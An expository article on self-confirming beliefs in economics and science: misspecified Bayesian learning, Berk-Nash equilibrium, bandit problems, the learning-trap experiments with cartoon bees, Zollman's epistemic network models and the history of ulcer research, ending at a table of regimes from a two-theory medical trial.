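# Self-confirming beliefs: when what a researcher believes decides what data she collects

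## How a belief can select the evidence that supports it

A self-confirming belief is a belief that leads its holder to gather evidence that agrees with it, whether or not it is true. Economists have discussed such beliefs since at least the 1930s, and have had a mathematical theory of them since the late 1980s. The setting is an ordinary one. An ecologist who wants to know where a rare frog lives cannot survey every pond in the country, so she starts where she thinks frogs are likely, and what she finds there shapes where she looks next. Her work runs in a loop:

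1. She holds a belief: the frog lives mostly in lowland ponds.
2. She picks the observation that looks most worthwhile given that belief, a survey of lowland ponds.
3. She gets a result: frogs in some of the ponds.
4. She revises her belief in the light of the result, and returns to step 2.

This is a belief-data loop. It is usually useful to her, because nobody can look everywhere. It becomes a problem when she holds a false belief and, because of it, collects only observations that cannot show it is false. If the frog is more common in the mountains, she cannot find that out by surveying only the lowlands, however many surveys she does.

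This loop resembles several better-known errors but differs from each. In a biased reading of the evidence, the ecologist would have a report of mountain frogs and explain it away. In the loop, she has no such report, and she may correctly weigh all the evidence she does have. Publication bias occurs when results are obtained but not published, so publishing them would correct it. In the loop, nobody has made the observation. A self-fulfilling prophecy makes a belief true, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The ecologist's belief does not affect where the frogs live.

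### Revising a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of step 4. It treats a belief as a set of probabilities over rival hypotheses. When a result $y$ comes in, the learner takes the odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to $y$:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid y)}{P(h_2\mid y)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\frac{P(y\mid h_1)}{P(y\mid h_2)}$$

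Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses: it lands heads 60% of the time, or 30% of the time. A head doubles the odds in favour of 60% (0.6/0.3). A tail multiplies them by 4/7 (0.4/0.7), so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. If she starts with even odds, sees 50 heads in 100 tosses and applies Bayes' rule correctly, she ends at almost 800 to 1 for the 60% hypothesis, even though it is false.

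To predict which false hypothesis wins, one needs a measure of how badly each of them predicts. Statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the true probability of a result is $q(y)$ and hypothesis $\theta$ puts it at $q_\theta(y)$, then

$$KL(q\,\|\,q_\theta)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{q_\theta(y)}$$

This divergence measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts than the truth does, averaged over data from the true source. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. For example, the hypothesis that a coin never lands tails, which a single tail would refute, has infinite divergence from a fair coin.

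A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain technical conditions, as independent observations accumulate, the belief of a Bayesian with a misspecified model narrows to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe.

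*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a fair coin and a learner who allows four values for the chance of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 respectively. Her belief settles on 0.6, which has the smallest divergence, and more tosses only make her surer of it. How fast it settles depends on the drift, which is the average change per observation in the log odds between two theories and equals the difference between their divergences. Between 0.6 and 0.3 the drift is only about 0.067 per toss, but it keeps accumulating.

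When the drift is zero, the learner's belief never settles. Suppose the coin is fair, but she allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as its probability of heads. Both hypotheses fit equally badly, so the log odds between them follow a random walk. She will be almost certain of 0.25, later almost certain of 0.75, then back again, forever. Berk had already shown with an example that belief need not converge when the model is wrong.

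### When the learner picks her own data

The coin lands as it lands, whatever the learner thinks of it. In a belief-data loop the data are endogenous, meaning that their content depends on her own choices and so on her beliefs. In symbols, at time $t$ she holds belief $\mu_t$, picks the option $a_t$ that is best given $\mu_t$, and then sees a result

$$y_t\sim Q(\cdot\mid a_t)$$

where $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ is the true distribution of results under option $a$. Lowland ponds and mountain ponds have different distributions, and she draws from the one she picked.

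This changes Berk's result in one respect, and most of the cases in the literature depend on that change. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if the learner's behaviour settles down, her belief narrows to the hypotheses with the smallest *weighted* divergence, where each option counts in proportion to how often she picks it. An option she never picks has weight zero, so she can go on believing anything about it that her hypotheses allow.

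A learner can stay wrong permanently because she never tests the option she misjudges, or because the truth is not among her hypotheses. These two faults need different remedies, and economists have a separate equilibrium concept for each.

### Never testing the better option

*A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. She knows that there are 90 balls in these three colours, but not how many there are of each. A winning bet pays one euro and a losing bet pays nothing, and after each draw she learns only whether she won. Black is the best bet and wins half the time.

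Suppose she bets on black a few times at the start and is unlucky (the chance of losing five in a row is 1 in 32). She switches to green and wins 35 times in 90, or about 39%. That is better than the one in three she would expect from an urn with equal numbers of each color, so she stays with green. In the long run she learns the share of green balls exactly, but she learns nothing about how the other 55 balls split between black and yellow, because a lost bet on green does not tell her which of the two was drawn. She may think that 28 are black and 27 are yellow. Black would then win only 31% of the time, so given her belief she is right never to bet on it again, though the mistake costs her an average of 11 cents a draw.

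Even a careful and patient bettor can fall into this trap. She would experiment more at the start, but the value she sees in further experiments shrinks to nothing as her belief settles. The trap arises because she sees so little. If someone showed her the ball after every draw, she would learn the whole composition of the urn whatever she bet on.

The general definition has two conditions. Let $U(a,\mu)$ be the payoff that the learner expects from option $a$ under belief $\mu$, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ be the distribution of results that hypothesis $\theta$ predicts for that option. A choice $a^*$ and a belief $\mu^*$ form a self-confirming equilibrium if

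- $U(a^*,\mu^*)\ge U(a,\mu^*)$ for every option $a$, and
- $\mu^*$ gives probability one to hypotheses $\theta$ for which $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a^*)=Q(\cdot\mid a^*)$.

So the choice is best given the belief, and nothing the choice reveals contradicts the belief. The second condition applies only to $a^*$, so she may be arbitrarily wrong about everything else. Her belief may even assign zero probability to the true composition of the urn.

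### Leaving the truth off the list

The other fault can persist even in someone who regularly tries all her options. Esponda and Pouzo's 2014 paper gives an example based on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and her comments have no effect. But she does not know about regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one. She believes that the second performance equals the first, plus a fixed effect of praise or of criticism, plus noise.

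Suppose a teacher begins by praising every above-average performance and criticising the rest. The students she criticises have just done badly, so they do better next time, by 0.80 standard deviations on average. The students she praises do worse next time, by the same average amount. She concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and starts to criticise some decent performances too.

That changes her data. Esponda and Pouzo assume that criticising good work damages her reputation in proportion to how good the work was. If the loss is about 1.81 per standard deviation, their formulas put the equilibrium cutoff at one standard deviation above average, and she criticises everything below it, which is 84% of all performances. The students she criticises now include some who did well, so the apparent benefit of criticism falls to 0.29. But she now praises only the most exceptional performances,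 which are followed by the largest average declines, so the apparent harm of praise grows to 1.53. By acting on her false belief, she has widened the apparent advantage of criticism over praise from 1.60 to 1.81 and so strengthened her evidence for that belief.

Unlike the woman at the urn, the instructor sees data that contradict her belief. When a student scores −2 and she criticises him, she expects his next score to average about −1.7, but the true average is 0. She keeps her belief because every hypothesis she is willing to consider makes this kind of error, and hers fits the data best. If she used the same data to estimate how much of the first score carries over into the second, she would find that none of it does and that her comments have no effect.

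For cases like hers, Esponda and Pouzo weaken the second condition. A choice $a^*$ and a belief $\mu^*$ form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if

- $U(a^*,\mu^*)\ge U(a,\mu^*)$ for every option $a$, and
- $\mu^*$ gives probability one to hypotheses $\theta$ that minimise $KL\big(Q(\cdot\mid a^*)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a^*)\big)$.

The belief now only has to fit the data as well as the best-fitting hypothesis on the list. If the learner mixes several options, each must be best given the belief, and the divergence is the weighted average from before. When the list includes the truth, the smallest possible divergence is zero, so the best-fitting hypotheses predict the observed data perfectly and a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming one.

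Better data can help a learner even when her hypotheses are wrong. If the instructor tossed a coin to decide between praise and criticism, both groups of students would be average to begin with, and neither group's average score would change. She would conclude, correctly, that her comments make no difference. Her model would still predict individual scores badly, but it would no longer mislead her about whether to praise or criticise. Her error comes from combining that model with her way of choosing whom to criticise, so fixing either one would correct it.

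### Where the concepts come from

Friedrich Hayek remarked in 1937 that an economy may be in equilibrium only because some people have no chance of learning the facts that would change their plans. Frank Hahn used this idea to define equilibrium in his 1973 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, saying that an economy is in equilibrium when the messages it generates give people no reason to change their theories or policies. He was less clear about how much contrary evidence a person should need, saying only that an agent gives up a theory when it is "sufficiently and systematically falsified". Larry Levine (1999) complained with some justification in *The Notion Of Equilibrium In Microeconomic Theory* that neither adverb is precise.

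Game theory made this idea precise. In his undergraduate thesis at Bocconi University in 1987, Pierpaolo Battigalli defined a "conjectural equilibrium", in which each player does what is best given her guesses about the others, and what she sees afterwards confirms those guesses. Battigalli (2012), in *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, retells an example from the thesis. Two players each have a safe move and a risky one. The first player's safe move always earns 2, while her risky move earns 3 if the second player plays safe and 0 if not. The second player's safe move always earns 1, while her risky move earns 2 if the first player plays safe and 0 if not. If each expects the other to take the risk, both play safe. Both expectations are wrong, but neither player finds out, because a safe move earns the same whatever the other player does.

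Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, independently arrived at nearly the same idea and gave it the name it now has. Unlike Battigalli's players, who may see less, theirs see everything that happens in the game and can be wrong only about what would have happened if somebody had moved differently.

Neither concept was about people with wrong models. Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green had sketched a theory of such people in 1973, and Alan Kirman had modelled firms with mistaken theories in 1975, but nobody had systematically connected this work to what Berk had proved in statistics. Esponda and Pouzo made the connection in the paper they circulated in 2014 and published in 2016, and they put Berk's name in "Berk-Nash" to credit him.

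### Stable and fragile beliefs

A learner could stay at an equilibrium once she reached it, but she may never reach one. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from earlier work by Nyarko, a seller never settles on a price. She can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so she earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. She believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. This assumption is harmless with only two prices, but the limits she sets on the line's height and slope exclude the true line.

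While she charges 2, the best line her model allows predicts 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100, so she raises the price. While she charges 10, she sells 2 units, and her best lines predict 27 to 30 sales at the low price, for revenue of 54 to 60, so she cuts it again. In the only equilibrium, she charges the high price one time in 36 in the long run. The data her beliefs lead her to collect undermine those beliefs instead of protecting them, because her model is wrong in a particular way.

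Esponda and Pouzo call a pattern of behaviour stable if the learner's choices converge to it with positive probability. The term can also describe a belief to which the learning process converges with positive probability. They proved that if behaviour converges, it must converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But not every Berk-Nash equilibrium is stable, and identifying the stable ones requires further conditions.

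A fragile belief fits the data it leads the learner to collect, but a small change would overturn it, such as a run of unusual results, a few extra samples, or a rival theory the learner had not considered. A belief can be both stable and fragile. An unlucky start can be enough to make the woman at the urn believe in green, and if left alone she may keep that belief forever, so it is stable. But if a rule made her bet on black once in every ten draws, and she had not ruled out a mostly black urn from the beginning, she would see black win half the time and switch. Economists and computer scientists call this exploration, which means collecting data that current beliefs give no reason to collect, often by choosing at random. The instructor already praises some students and criticises others, and praising and criticising a few more, picked by her usual rule, would not change her belief. A rival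 theory that allows for regression to the mean would change it, and she could test that theory on the records she already has.

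## Researchers who abandon a treatment that works

Suppose a researcher treats patients one at a time and can give each one either of two treatments. Doctors have used the old treatment for decades and know that it cures 50% of patients. The new one cures 60%, but nobody knows that yet, and she can find out only by using it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing two machines has to play each to learn how often it pays, and every play on the worse one costs her money.

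She starts with a uniform prior, which means that she thinks every cure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for the new treatment. After $s$ cures and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule puts her estimate of the cure rate at

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

She thinks only of the current patient, so she uses the new treatment while this estimate is at least 50%, which holds as long as cures at least equal failures. The first time failures outnumber cures, she goes back to the old treatment. She learns nothing about the new treatment from using the old one, so her estimate stays the same and she never tries the new one again.

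Let $h$ be the chance that failures ever pull ahead by one. Either the first patient is a failure, with probability 0.4, or the first patient recovers, and then failures have to gain a lead of one twice over, which has probability $h^2$. So

$$h=0.4+0.6\,h^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The new treatment cures more often than it fails, so failures do not always catch up, which rules out 1. She therefore has a 2/3 chance of dropping the better treatment for good. In 40% of cases she drops it after a single patient.

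When she gives up, her estimate is between 33% and just under 50%, and from then on she cures an average of one fewer patient in every ten. Her belief and her choice form a self-confirming equilibrium, because the old treatment is best given what she believes, and it cures half her patients, as she expects. The belief is stable in that the process often ends there, but it is also very fragile, because one more cure at the moment she gives up would bring her estimate back to exactly 50% and she would carry on. If a rule required her to try the treatment on one more patient the first time she wanted to stop, her chance of abandoning it for good would fall from 67% to 53%. If the rule required her to use it on every tenth patient forever, the chance would fall to zero.

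The only mistake she can make is to abandon a treatment that works. If the new treatment cured only 40% of patients, she would be certain to drop it eventually, and she would be right to. She would also be certain to drop it if it cured exactly 50%.

A researcher who starts out more hopeful is less likely to abandon a treatment that works. Statisticians describe beliefs about a cure rate with beta distributions. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior gives an estimate of $a/(a+b)$ before the first patient, and each cure then adds one to $a$ and each failure adds one to $b$. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). With a Beta(3,1) prior, the researcher stops only if failures lead by three, which happens with probability $(2/3)^3=8/27$, or about 30%.

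| Prior | Opening estimate | Chance of dropping a treatment that cures 60% | Average number of patients given a treatment that cures 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 67% | 5 |
| Beta(2,1) | 67% | 44% | 10 |
| Beta(3,1) | 75% | 30% | 15 |

Although the opening estimate of 75% is further from the truth than the estimate of 50%, it makes her less likely to abandon a treatment that works, because she keeps collecting data. But if the new treatment is bad, the hopeful researcher uses it on three times as many patients before she finds out, as the last column shows.

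### Thinking ahead

This researcher is short-sighted, because she gives no weight to how trying the new treatment on one patient would help her choose for all the later ones. Michael Rothschild (1974), in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, studied a learner who does consider future choices. The learner is a shop that can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely a customer is to buy at either. The shop maximises its profits over the whole future, counting later profits somewhat less than earlier ones, so it is willing to lose money today in order to learn. Rothschild proved that it still eventually settles on one price, and that with positive probability it settles on the wrong one. Two shops with identical customers can therefore go on charging different prices forever, even though each experimented as much as was profitable.

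The medical example shows why. Suppose the researcher starts from the uniform prior and discounts future patients only slightly, valuing each patient's recovery at 99% of the previous patient's. If the first four patients all fail to recover, she estimates the new treatment's cure rate at one in six, so using it once more would produce 0.33 fewer expected cures than the old treatment. At best, that one patient would reveal the exact cure rate. She sees only a 1 in 32 chance that the rate exceeds 50%, and the expected gain from learning it, discounted and summed over all future patients, is 0.26 of a cure. One patient could never reveal that much, so the actual benefit is even smaller, and she stops.

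A treatment that cures 60% of patients has a 2.6% chance of failing four times in a row. A patient researcher is therefore much less likely than an impatient one to abandon a treatment that works, but she still might. An even more patient researcher would give up only after a longer run of failures, yet if she discounts the future at all, some run is long enough to make her stop. The bettor at the urn stopped experimenting for the same reason.

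### Hot stoves and cartoon bees

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) argued from models and simulations that anyone who repeats what has worked and avoids what has not will end up biased against new or risky options, because these are the most likely to look worse at first than they are. They called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. The researcher who drops a new treatment that is exactly as good as the old one is an example. An observer might say that she dislikes risk or resists change, though she does neither. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes the learner stick longer with options that really are bad, as the table above also shows.

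Their argument concerned what learners would do if they followed certain rules. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) tested whether people fall into such traps, using cartoon bees. Participants saw one bee at a time and chose whether to approach it. The bees differed in several features, two of which determined whether approaching a bee gained or lost points. For instance, a participant might lose points by approaching bees with two legs and single wings and gain points by approaching any others. Avoiding a bee left her score unchanged. One group learned what a bee was like only by approaching it, while a comparison group saw the outcome whatever they chose.

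Most people in the comparison group learned the correct rule. In the group that had to approach a bee to learn about it, only about 20% did. About 45% settled on a rule that used only one of the two features, such as avoiding every bee with two legs. A participant who follows that rule avoids all the harmful bees, so she never suffers a loss. People who adopted it were typically convinced they had mastered the task. But she also avoids the harmless two-legged bees, which make up a third of the bees that would have earned her points if all combinations of the two features are equally common.

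This trap is in one respect worse than the one with the two treatments, because the participant misjudges bees of a kind she may never have approached, whereas the researcher had tried the treatment she misjudged. A few bad experiences with some two-legged bees lead the participant to avoid the rest. Rich and Gureckis attribute this to selective attention. People who find that one feature predicts the outcome stop attending to the others, which is ordinarily a sensible way to learn. Rich and Gureckis tried several interventions that should have helped, but people still fell into the trap.

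Later studies have mostly supported the finding. The replication database FORRT's *The limits of learning* page lists two successful outcomes and one mixed outcome among attempts to repeat or reproduce the work. In one of the successes, a 2023 replication of the first experiment, participants were somewhat less accurate overall but showed a similar difference between conditions. In *The role of attentional processes*, which reports two eye-tracking experiments with 324 people, many participants again used a single feature and missed rewards. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) also replicated the trap, but fewer people fell into it when losses were frequent.

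A trapped learner who sees somebody else happily approach two-legged bees has reason to wonder why. In two of three experiments by Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, trapped learners were more likely to escape if they could observe another person's choices. But in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), the same researchers found that most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner who used the best rule, because they had difficulty working out the rule from the partner's choices.

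### When everybody hears the bad news

Scientists do not have to guess at each other's findings in this way, because they publish them. If one researcher is unlucky with the new treatment, her colleagues' better results can correct her. But the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that sharing results can also make researchers more likely to abandon a treatment that works.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers who think a new treatment is better than the old one with probability 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which have probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four hear both results, each multiplies her odds by $(0.4/0.6)^2$, and their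 probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody uses it, and no further evidence about it will ever arrive. The chance that both researchers get discouraging results is $0.4^2$, or 16%.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.56. She would have run another experiment, which might have gone better, and the others could have learned from it later. Her colleague's evidence was sound and she was right to take it into account, but it did harm, only because it stopped her from collecting more.

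Zollman tested how general this is by simulating larger groups with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998.

1. Each researcher receives a random starting probability that the new treatment is better than the old. Everyone knows how well the old one works, and the new one is in fact slightly better.
2. Each uses the treatment she currently thinks better and records the results.
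3. Each sees her own results and those of the colleagues to whom she is connected, and updates by Bayes' rule.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone has gone over to the old treatment, or until everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

Zollman compared three ways of connecting researchers. In a cycle, the researchers sit in a ring and each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is also connected to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. He ran each case 10,000 times. At every group size he tried, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. Researchers in the complete network were also by far the fastest.

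He then examined every possible network of three to six researchers. Density, the share of possible connections that exist, predicted failure better than any other common measure of a network's shape. How unequally connections were distributed among researchers was not correlated with success. The wheel therefore does worse than the cycle because it has more connections, not because of the influence of the person at the hub.

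Two differences between dense and sparse networks explain the result. After a discouraging round, about four times as many researchers changed treatments in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to lose that last user in the next round. In this second case, each network has only one new set of results, so the difference must come from what the researchers already believe. Researchers in the complete network have been averaging the same evidence, and the last user of the new treatment is usually close to giving up.

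In 2010 Zollman published a version in which researchers are unsure about both treatments and may hold any estimate of either, represented by a beta distribution. Each treats 1,000 patients per round, the true cure rates are 50% and 49.9%, and the simulation lasts 10,000 rounds. The cycle again did best and the complete network worst. Zollman then gave the researchers much firmer initial opinions, some as firm as if they had already treated thousands of patients. The order reversed, and the complete network did best. Researchers with such firm opinions do not abandon a treatment over a few bad rounds, so they can safely see everyone's results. Those who had firm opinions but saw few results did badly, because they still disagreed when the simulation ended. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, point out that this failure depends on when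 Zollman ended the simulation. Given enough time, researchers in all of these networks would have reached the truth.

Zollman concluded that a community needs diversity of opinion for a while but must eventually lose it. Either sparse communication or firm opinions can keep several treatments in use during that time.

### How often would this matter?

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the order of the three networks would stay the same whatever the parameters. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this by rerunning his model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They measured how much more often the cycle reaches the better treatment than the complete network does, which they call the Zollman effect.

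Zollman's two treatments differed by one cure in a thousand patients. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, with ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the effect is below two percentage points when the cure rates are 50% and 51%. When the better treatment cures 52.5%, the effect has disappeared because both networks almost always succeed.

A small change in the possible cure rates makes a large difference to how often a round of data is misleading. In this version of the model, each researcher considers only two possibilities, that the new treatment is better than the old by a certain margin or worse by the same margin. When the new treatment is in fact better and the possible cure rates are 50.1% and 49.9%, a round of 1,000 patients moves the log odds towards the truth by 0.008 on average, while luck typically moves them by about 0.13 in either direction, so the result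 is mostly noise. If the possible rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, a round of the same size moves the log odds towards the truth by 5 on average, and luck typically moves them by about 3. Misleading rounds are then uncommon, and several at once are rare.

The effect also shrinks in larger groups, because more researchers produce more data. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original cure rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, and the cycle found it every time. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average while the cycle took 1,977, and few people would wait that much longer for an extra 0.88 percentage points. The effect grows when researchers treat fewer patients per round, because small samples are misleading more often.

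So the danger is confined to hard problems, with few researchers, small samples and treatments that hardly differ. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, and Zollman's ordering may always hold, though sometimes by a margin too small to detect. The bigger problem is with his practical suggestion, since, as they point out, it would have researchers look at less data exactly when data are scarce. Researchers could instead keep using both treatments for longer, or agree on how much evidence they need before dropping one. Either policy prevents early abandonment and lets everybody use all the results.

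A model that Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld published in 2016 supports this advice. Its researchers usually choose whichever option has worked best so far, but with some fixed probability they try the other one. The cycle did better when they explored in only 5% of cases, and the complete network did better when they explored in 35%. Rosenstock and colleagues found that in this model too, both differences shrink as the problem gets easier. Communication does harm in these models only when it stops researchers from testing an option, and those who explore regardless of what they hear keep testing both. But it is hard to get anyone to explore. A researcher who tries the less promising treatment risks a worse result herself, while all her colleagues benefit from what she learns, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

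Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is, and that sparse networks slow a community down and can help polarise it. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searched for the best of many possible solutions and sometimes did better when their members had less information about each other. These experiments support the general idea, though their tasks differ from choosing between two treatments.

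### Stomach ulcers and bacteria

Zollman illustrated his 2010 model with the history of research on stomach ulcers. By the end of the nineteenth century, doctors had two theories of what causes ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. Several people had seen bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other animals. The acid theory gained support from 1915, when antacids proved to relieve the symptoms. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. He concluded that earlier sightings were due to contamination, and most researchers dropped the bacterial theory.

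They were wrong to drop it. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw it with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall later showed that it causes most ulcers and that antibiotics cure them. Marshall had so much trouble convincing people that he drank a culture of the bacteria. He fell ill and cured himself. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

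Zollman suggested that things might have gone better if fewer people had heard of Palmer's study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it. Frey and Šešelja reply that this conclusion is not justified. The benefit appears only for some settings of the model, and nobody has shown that ulcer research in the 1950s matches them. It also depends on the model's simplifications. When Frey and Šešelja made some of Zollman's assumptions more realistic in earlier work, it did not appear even in some typical cases of difficult research. It had not appeared in models where scientists exchange arguments either.

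A common defence of Zollman's model is that it need only show how researchers could come to abandon a treatment that works. Frey and Šešelja answer with a parody by the economist Paul Pfleiderer, a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, car crashes and job losses, and so implies that people should drink alcohol all day. The same defence would cover that model too. A possible explanation is useful only if one can tell which real situations it might apply to.

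Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, reports a reply by Zollman and Conor Mayo-Wilson. They argue that a model meant to show that something can happen may not need validation against data, and that simplified historical cases and arguments for its plausibility can be enough. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja partly agrees. She treats the model as a proof, within the theory of scientific rationality, that individually reasonable scientists can make up an unreliable community, but she does not think it explains what happened with ulcers.

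The history gives further reasons to side with the critics on that point. In Zollman's model a community goes wrong through bad luck, and more data of the same sort would tend to correct it. But Palmer's result was not bad luck, because another thousand samples with the same stain would probably have shown nothing again. A colleague who stubbornly repeated his study would have ended up agreeing with him. More communication might also have helped. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

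The way the episode ended does not fit the model either. Zollman's researchers learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so they never go back to it once they have all abandoned it. But by 1978, ulcer researchers were reporting that acid control relieved ulcers without curing them, and that symptoms came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. This evidence against the favoured theory made people readier to consider another.

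Even so, the belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach was self-confirming. Most researchers held it after 1954, so for about twenty years hardly anyone looked for the bacteria, and hardly anyone found them. This would have been true however quickly news of Palmer's study spread.

### Does caution make it worse?

All the learners so far judge a treatment by the average cure rate their beliefs imply. But many people prefer known odds to unknown odds even when the two look equally good on average, which economists call uncertainty aversion. This preference seems bound to make the trap harder to escape, because a researcher knows the odds of the treatment she already uses but not of one she has never tried.

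An example bears this out. The old treatment cures 50% of patients. There are two new ones, A and B, and a disease that has one of two causes. If it has the first cause, A cures 80% and B cures 30%. If it has the second, the figures are the other way round. Whatever probability a researcher gives to the first cause, at least one of the new treatments has an expected cure rate of 55% or more. So a researcher who goes by averages always leaves the old treatment. One who judges each treatment by its worst case counts both new ones as 30% and stays where she is. The old treatment works equally well against both causes and so tells her nothing about which one she faces. She will stay there forever, although one of the other two would cure 80% of her patients. (Tossing a coin between A and B for each patient would cure 55% on average under either cause, so the example assumes that she compares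 single treatments and does not think of mixing them.)

Battigalli and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2015, in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*. If people can observe their own payoffs, a more uncertainty-averse person can get stuck in any choice that a less averse person could get stuck in, and possibly in others. Someone who has long used an option knows its odds, so greater aversion to uncertainty lowers the value to her of the alternatives but not of the familiar option.

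The proof relies on people having no doubt about the familiar option. They are unsure which of their models is right, but they take for granted that one of them is. Formenti's master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), drops that assumption. Here people worry that none of their models is correct, so they mark down each option according to how badly it might turn out if the truth differed from their models, giving less weight to larger differences. Under this rule, the pattern from 2015 no longer holds in general, because more aversion can remove an equilibrium as well as add one.

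Caution can lead a researcher to abandon a treatment that works. Suppose that the familiar treatment cures half of all patients and does nothing for the rest, while an alternative gives every patient partial relief, which she values at 0.45 of a cure. If she trusts her records, she values the familiar treatment at 0.5 of a cure and keeps using it. If she begins to fear that her records are a poor guide to the next patient, she values the familiar treatment less, and she switches once its value falls below 0.45.

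Formenti identifies two assumptions that together restore the 2015 pattern. The first is that players observe their own payoffs, and the second is, roughly, that they do not worry about departures from their models that their own observations rule out. A researcher who meets both conditions may distrust her beliefs about untried treatments, but she does not doubt the cure rate in her own records. Greater aversion can then only add to the choices she might get stuck in.

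## A medical trial guided by two wrong theories

The researcher who abandoned a good treatment had the truth among her hypotheses, but went wrong because she stopped collecting the data that would have led her to it. A researcher who considers only two theories, both false, can be wrong even about the treatment she is using. A small invented trial shows when such a researcher settles on a theory, when she never settles, and how much random testing it takes to change her mind.

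The researcher is choosing between treatments A and B. According to theory 1, A cures 70% of patients and B cures 30%. According to theory 2, A cures 30% and B cures 70%. She gives each patient the treatment that the likelier theory recommends, and tosses a coin if the theories are equally likely.

By Bayes' rule, a cure on A multiplies the odds in favour of theory 1 by 7/3, and a failure on A multiplies them by 3/7. For B, the two factors are swapped. So she can keep score by giving theory 1 a point for each cure on A and each failure on B, and theory 2 a point for each failure on A and each cure on B. If she started with even odds, a theory that leads by one point has a probability of 70%, and one that leads by five points has a probability of 98.6%.

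Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the true cure rates. Counting changes in favour of theory 1 as positive, the drift in the log odds per patient while she uses each treatment is

$$d_A=(2p_A-1)\ln\tfrac{7}{3},\qquad d_B=(1-2p_B)\ln\tfrac{7}{3}$$

where $\ln\frac{7}{3}$ is about 0.85. How the trial ends depends on the signs of these two numbers.

| True cure rates | Drift while she uses A | Drift while she uses B | Long-run belief |
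|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 60% | +0.17 | −0.17 | Settles on either theory, depending on luck |
| A 40%, B 40% | −0.17 | +0.17 | Never settles |
| A 60%, B 40% | +0.17 | +0.17 | Settles on theory 1 |

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, call these three regimes self-confirming, self-defeating and uniform dominance.

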